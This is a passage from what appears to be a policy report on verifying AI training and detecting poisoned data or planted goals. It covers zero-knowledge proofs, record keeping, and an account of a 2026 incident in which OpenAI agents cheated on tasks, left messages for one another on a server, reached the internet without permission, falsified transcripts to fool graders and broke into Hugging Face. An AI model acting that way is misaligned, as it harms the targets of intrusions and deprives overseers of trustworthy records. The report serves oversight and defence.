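| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion weights | Records every update and replays 1% | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Measured; not a zero-knowledge proof |
| Sun and colleagues | 10 million weights | Every calculation in an update | Under 1 second per update | Measured |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion weights | One LoRA update | About 250 seconds | Measured, as cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
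| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA additions of two sizes | Every LoRA update, within a tolerance | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update | Measured by the developers |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 405 billion weights | Random parts of pre-training | 2% to 10% added to training; 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs to prove one full update | Projected |

The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. The backward half of an update calculates how each weight should change, and nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in a GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their highest-risk problem, and their estimate of 36 months to a usable prototype depends on solving it. They say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research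 Institute, proposes rerunning calculations on isolated machines instead, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B".

The proposed checks also suit a regulator better than someone looking for a backdoor. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mainly want to enforce limits on computing power. They calculate that 49 random checks of the training inputs would give a 99% chance of catching a trainer who had secretly used 10% more data. By the same formula, catching 250 extra documents among ten million would take about 184,000 checks. Faulty chips add another difficulty, because an insider could try to pass off tampering as one of the roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors the researchers expect in a run of this size.

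Keeping the data secret also prevents a verifier from recognising poison in it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the dataset. But 250 poisoned documents in ten million would stay below almost any limit, even if the classifier recognised them all. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a proof that takes less computation, but shows only that the finished model performs as well as claimed on inputs chosen by an auditor. A backdoored model could easily pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

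A company's own security team can usually read the training data, so it has little need for zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs would be more useful to an outside auditor investigating the company's executives if the company refused to hand over its data.

### What reinforcement learning would need

Liu and Sharma tested pre-training, where the data exists before the update. Their program could treat stored rollouts and scores as the batch, but the certificate would then have the same gap as a replay from stored rollouts. Someone who had planted rollouts or changed the grader's instructions could still get a valid certificate for every update.

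To cover this gap, the record would have to link each rollout to the weights, random seed and settings that produced it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list these links among the extensions their design would need. They would also record the fixed model that many methods use to limit how far the trained model can drift from it. A grader that is a short program, such as one that runs tests on code, could be part of the declared procedure, but a reward model would need a certificate for its own training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks that have fixed scoring rules, which don't require a reward model certificate.

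Some scores and rollouts depend on things outside the computer's control, such as a human rater or a web search. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every computation that relies on such a source, even if both sides have much more time than the computation took. It also shows that these proofs become possible if the source cryptographically signs each answer.

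In a training run, every hosted grader, rating service and search tool would sign what it returned. An insider could then not invent a favourable score without stealing the grader's key. But the signature would still be valid if the grader itself had a hidden preference.

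## What frontier developers record, and who reviews it

Most systems for proving what happened in a training run are still prototypes. If a developer found a planted goal in one of its models now, the investigation would depend on what records the company already keeps and whether anyone had been reviewing them.

### What to keep

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and collection time of every web document, and which model wrote each synthetic example. They also want a log of every filter and edit the developer applies to the data. If investigators later find poison, the log can help them work out which step introduced it or let it through. The developer should also log changes to the filters, because an attacker could replace a good filter with a worse one and then poison the data from outside the company.

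A web page can change after the developer copies it, so the developer has to keep the copy as well as the address.

Banerjee and Aarne propose keeping datasets in *write-once* storage, where nobody can change or delete a file after saving it. They would keep copies in several places, check the hashes periodically, and require more than one person to approve any change. Releasing a model would also take several approvals. The developer would record who approved the release, what tests the model had gone through, and how the company intended it to behave. This last record is easy to neglect, but without it a culprit could later claim that a planted preference had been company policy.

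The ideal record of the weights would be a snapshot at every training step, together with the gradients, optimizer state, settings, random seeds and batch of data. Banerjee and Aarne concede that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks.

### How much storage this would take

A full checkpoint commonly takes 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the working copy, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of two running averages that the optimizer needs. For a model with a trillion weights, that comes to 14 terabytes. The two-terabyte checkpoint in the Atlas example held only the working copy. The table shows three choices for a run of 100,000 steps.

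| What the developer keeps | Storage | What an investigator could do |
|---|---|---|
| A full checkpoint after every step | 1.4 exabytes | Load the model as it was before or after any step, and repeat any single step |
| A full checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 1.4 petabytes | Narrow a sudden change in behaviour to 1,000 steps, and repeat those steps if the data, code and settings survive |
| Only a 32-byte hash of each checkpoint | 3.2 megabytes | Confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but not recover a lost one |

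At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, the first choice would cost $28 million a month and the second $28,000. If the run lasted 90 days, the first would also require writing about 180 gigabytes per second.

The hashes take up almost no space, but computing them takes a lot of processing. At two gigabytes a second, one processor core would need almost two hours to hash a checkpoint, and a new checkpoint would arrive every 78 seconds. A thousand cores could hash each one in seven seconds.

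The second and third choices work well together. Investigators could load a checkpoint, repeat the next 1,000 steps and compare the hash after each step with the recorded one. The first mismatch would show where to look. This would take about 22 hours on the original machines, and it works only if the training is bitwise reproducible.

Text takes up much less storage than weights. At 20 tokens per weight, the model would train on 20 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes each, these would take up about 80 terabytes, which is less than six checkpoints would need. A million rollouts of a million tokens each would add only 4 terabytes. Storage costs are therefore a poor reason to discard training text, rollouts or graders, and a reader is far more likely to recognise poisoning in those than in a file of weights.

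### Three months of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had planted a goal in the models, but the case is useful here because OpenAI had logs of the agents' misconduct going back to April and has since published much of what it found in them.

The two dates on which training began come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI staff. The other dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

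| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to an internal server meant only for supplying software. This is the first known case |
| 7 May | Training begins for an experimental model |
| 8 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tries to misuse the server to reach the internet |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there for other agents |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet. An internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
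| 11 June | Training begins for a "highly persistent" model, apparently the one that later led the attack |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off. Staff on call trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the server's collapse. Staff find an unauthorised account and rebuild the server |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
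| 19 and 20 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the attack |

The file of 20 April predates the training run of 7 May, so it must have come from some other work.

After the talk, Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reported that OpenAI's staff had noticed nothing for more than a month after agents first reached the internet. OpenAI's later report contradicts this, saying that a team saw some of the activity around that time. The delay is therefore harder to excuse, because OpenAI took about 55 days from that first sighting to find out what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

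Missing logs had little to do with the delay. On 27 June, the staff on call worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. But OpenAI says that when it rebuilt the server in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the report as an account of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A company with perfect records of a planted goal could lose time in the same way if engineers had no clear duty to report oddities they noticed and nobody had a clear duty to stop the run.

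Training continued in the meantime, and some of the misconduct earned rewards. In one case, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, copied it and scored well, so training made that kind of cheating more likely.

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning, actions and answers in millions of stored rollouts. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the attack. In one run, agents also probed the systems around them more and more often. In one of the runs, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly flat, which hid a sharp rise in serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents.

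The same method could reveal a tampered reward, but only if investigators thought to measure the behaviour it encouraged. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight made it better at finding the behaviour in its rollouts.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what the incident looked like.

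### What outsiders could reconstruct

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate how training had produced the behaviour. METR wanted independent researchers to do these investigations, or at least review them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

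OpenAI then let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they reconstructed from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

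The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover these with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked the estimates against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. In a case of sabotage, investigators might need the order of events to tell whether an employee had caused a change or only discovered it.

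The investigators also had to find out how much was missing. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI ran a simpler, broader search and gave them nearly 1,200, including some they already had. The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that sent each one. From this, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any outsider who depends on records chosen by the company should run a similar check.

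About 7% of the transcripts contained falsifications, all of them small experiments and easy to spot. The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to see how they had solved the task, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That could be true despite the false transcripts if the logging system correctly stored a false output. Write-once storage would not help with a line that was false from the start, so investigators would need a second record from outside the agent's machine, such as a log of network traffic.

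Write-once storage would also have removed doubt about whether agents had tampered with the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had deleted or edited messages in a way that mattered, but can't rule it out.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI on this and other analysis. The model made mistakes and often adopted the agents' viewpoint uncritically. METR noticed no lies but is not confident that it would have detected them. If a company suspected that a model had a secret loyalty, it would be unwise to have that model or a close relative read the evidence. An older model trained before the suspected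 change might analyze the evidence less well, but the company could trust it more.

The investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents during training were outside its scope, so the evidence about what the models learned from their rewards comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, but METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it noted otherwise.

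### What the companies say they do now

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger safeguards for training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had reduced the number of permanent access rights and was improving how it collected and monitored security logs. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitored all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they would have to pause the work.

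In September, OpenAI followed this with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI recommended write-once storage for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also recommended that both people and AI agents review training data, and that developers keep the chain of thought away from graders. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star".

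These measures mainly concern models that misbehave, not employees who tamper. A write-once transcript preserves what the model did, but someone could still change the grader's instructions before the run. Reviewers looking for tasks that reward cheating might approve a task that subtly rewards loyalty to one company. None of these measures specifies who may change a reward or who must approve the change.

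A safety case could also cover tampering. The developer might claim that nobody had changed a grader without approval, and support this by showing that the hash of every grader used in the run was on a list of approved hashes. A reviewer could then look for weaknesses in the argument, for instance by asking who could edit that list.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The group consists of OpenAI's own safety leaders and makes recommendations to management. This arrangement is a reasonable check on an engineer but a weaker one on an executive, who may be among the people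 receiving the recommendations.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published security commitments, but these focus more on theft of the weights than on tampering with training. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its security with measures that included two-person approval for access to weights and stricter control of software changes. But it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the new standard was meant to stop. Restricting access to finished weights also does little to protect the rewards used in training. An error that gave Anthropic's reward code access to the reasoning in 8% of Mythos Preview's rollouts got past whatever review the code received.

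Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise calls for stronger protection against theft as models become more dangerous. Google's general engineering rules may be more relevant. Its internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, can block software from running on Google's servers unless a second engineer has reviewed the code. Google has also described using signed provenance for AI models. An auditor would still want to know whether these controls cover every dataset and grader used to train a Gemini model.

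### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to write technical documentation describing the training process, what the model is designed to optimise for, where the data came from, and how the developer selected and cleaned it. Regulators can ask to see this documentation. Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to keep earlier versions of it for ten years after a model's release. The European Commission can evaluate a model in some circumstances, and can ask for access to source code.

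This documentation describes the training the company planned. Everything in it could be accurate, and it could still omit that somebody replaced a grader for one afternoon. The Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, but these record how a system operates, not how its developer trained the model.

The Act also requires a public summary of the training content. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the largest web domains from which they collected text. This helps authors find out whether a company may have used their work, but it would be almost useless for finding tampering. If an employee added 250 poisoned documents to a dataset of ten million, the summary would probably not change. To expose the change, a record needs a hash of each dataset version, the name of whoever approved it, and the documents themselves.

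California has a similar rule for public summaries of training data. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is more relevant to tampering, because it requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders. Each company can choose its own methods, and the Act doesn't require an outside audit of training. When a company removes sensitive details from a document it publishes under the Act, it has to keep the full version for five years, but the Act doesn't require it to keep checkpoints or rollouts. However, a large developer that promised in its framework to keep signed training records could be fined if it failed to do so.

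New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep details of their safety tests for five years after they stopped using a model. Those records would have covered tests on the model, not its training. The state later agreed to bring the law closer to California's.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) set out how its practices fit the Californian act and the EU code. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and, in some cases, to models used only internally, where the risk is that they might evade oversight. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never intended for release. Rules that apply mainly after a model is released can leave months of training uncovered.

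### Cost, secrecy, privacy and speed

Storage is affordable if the developer keeps only some of the checkpoints, but reading the records costs more. OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but the company hasn't said how much of its total computing it monitors. METR's $400,000 is about $300 per transcript, though that sum also covered other analysis. At that rate, carefully reading a million rollouts would cost $300 million, so developers will have to use cheap checks on everything and save close reading for suspicious cases and a random sample.

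A complete archive would also be valuable to a thief, because it would contain the recipe for the model and a copy of the weights at every saved checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep the data filters secret even from much of their own staff by splitting the work between teams. They admit that this lowers productivity and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole process, who would also be well placed to poison it. Secrecy is a good reason to keep the archive on the company's premises, but it doesn't justify keeping auditors away from it. METR's investigators read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices, and outside witnesses to a log need only the hashes.

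Privacy conflicts with write-once storage. Training data can include personal information, which people in the EU have a right to get deleted in many circumstances. One solution is to encrypt each document with its own key and destroy the key when someone makes a valid request. This makes the document unreadable but keeps its place in the record. An insider could invent a request to destroy evidence, so the developer should log each deletion and have a second person approve it.

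Researchers may object most strongly to the delays. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their measures greatly reduce productivity, and expect companies to resist these measures unless they become easier to use. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases. A developer could reduce the burden by automatically recording data, code and graders when a run starts, and asking for human approval only when something differs from the approved version.

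Small experiments might not need human approval, but they should still be recorded automatically, because a loyalty planted in an experimental model could pass to a later model trained on its outputs.
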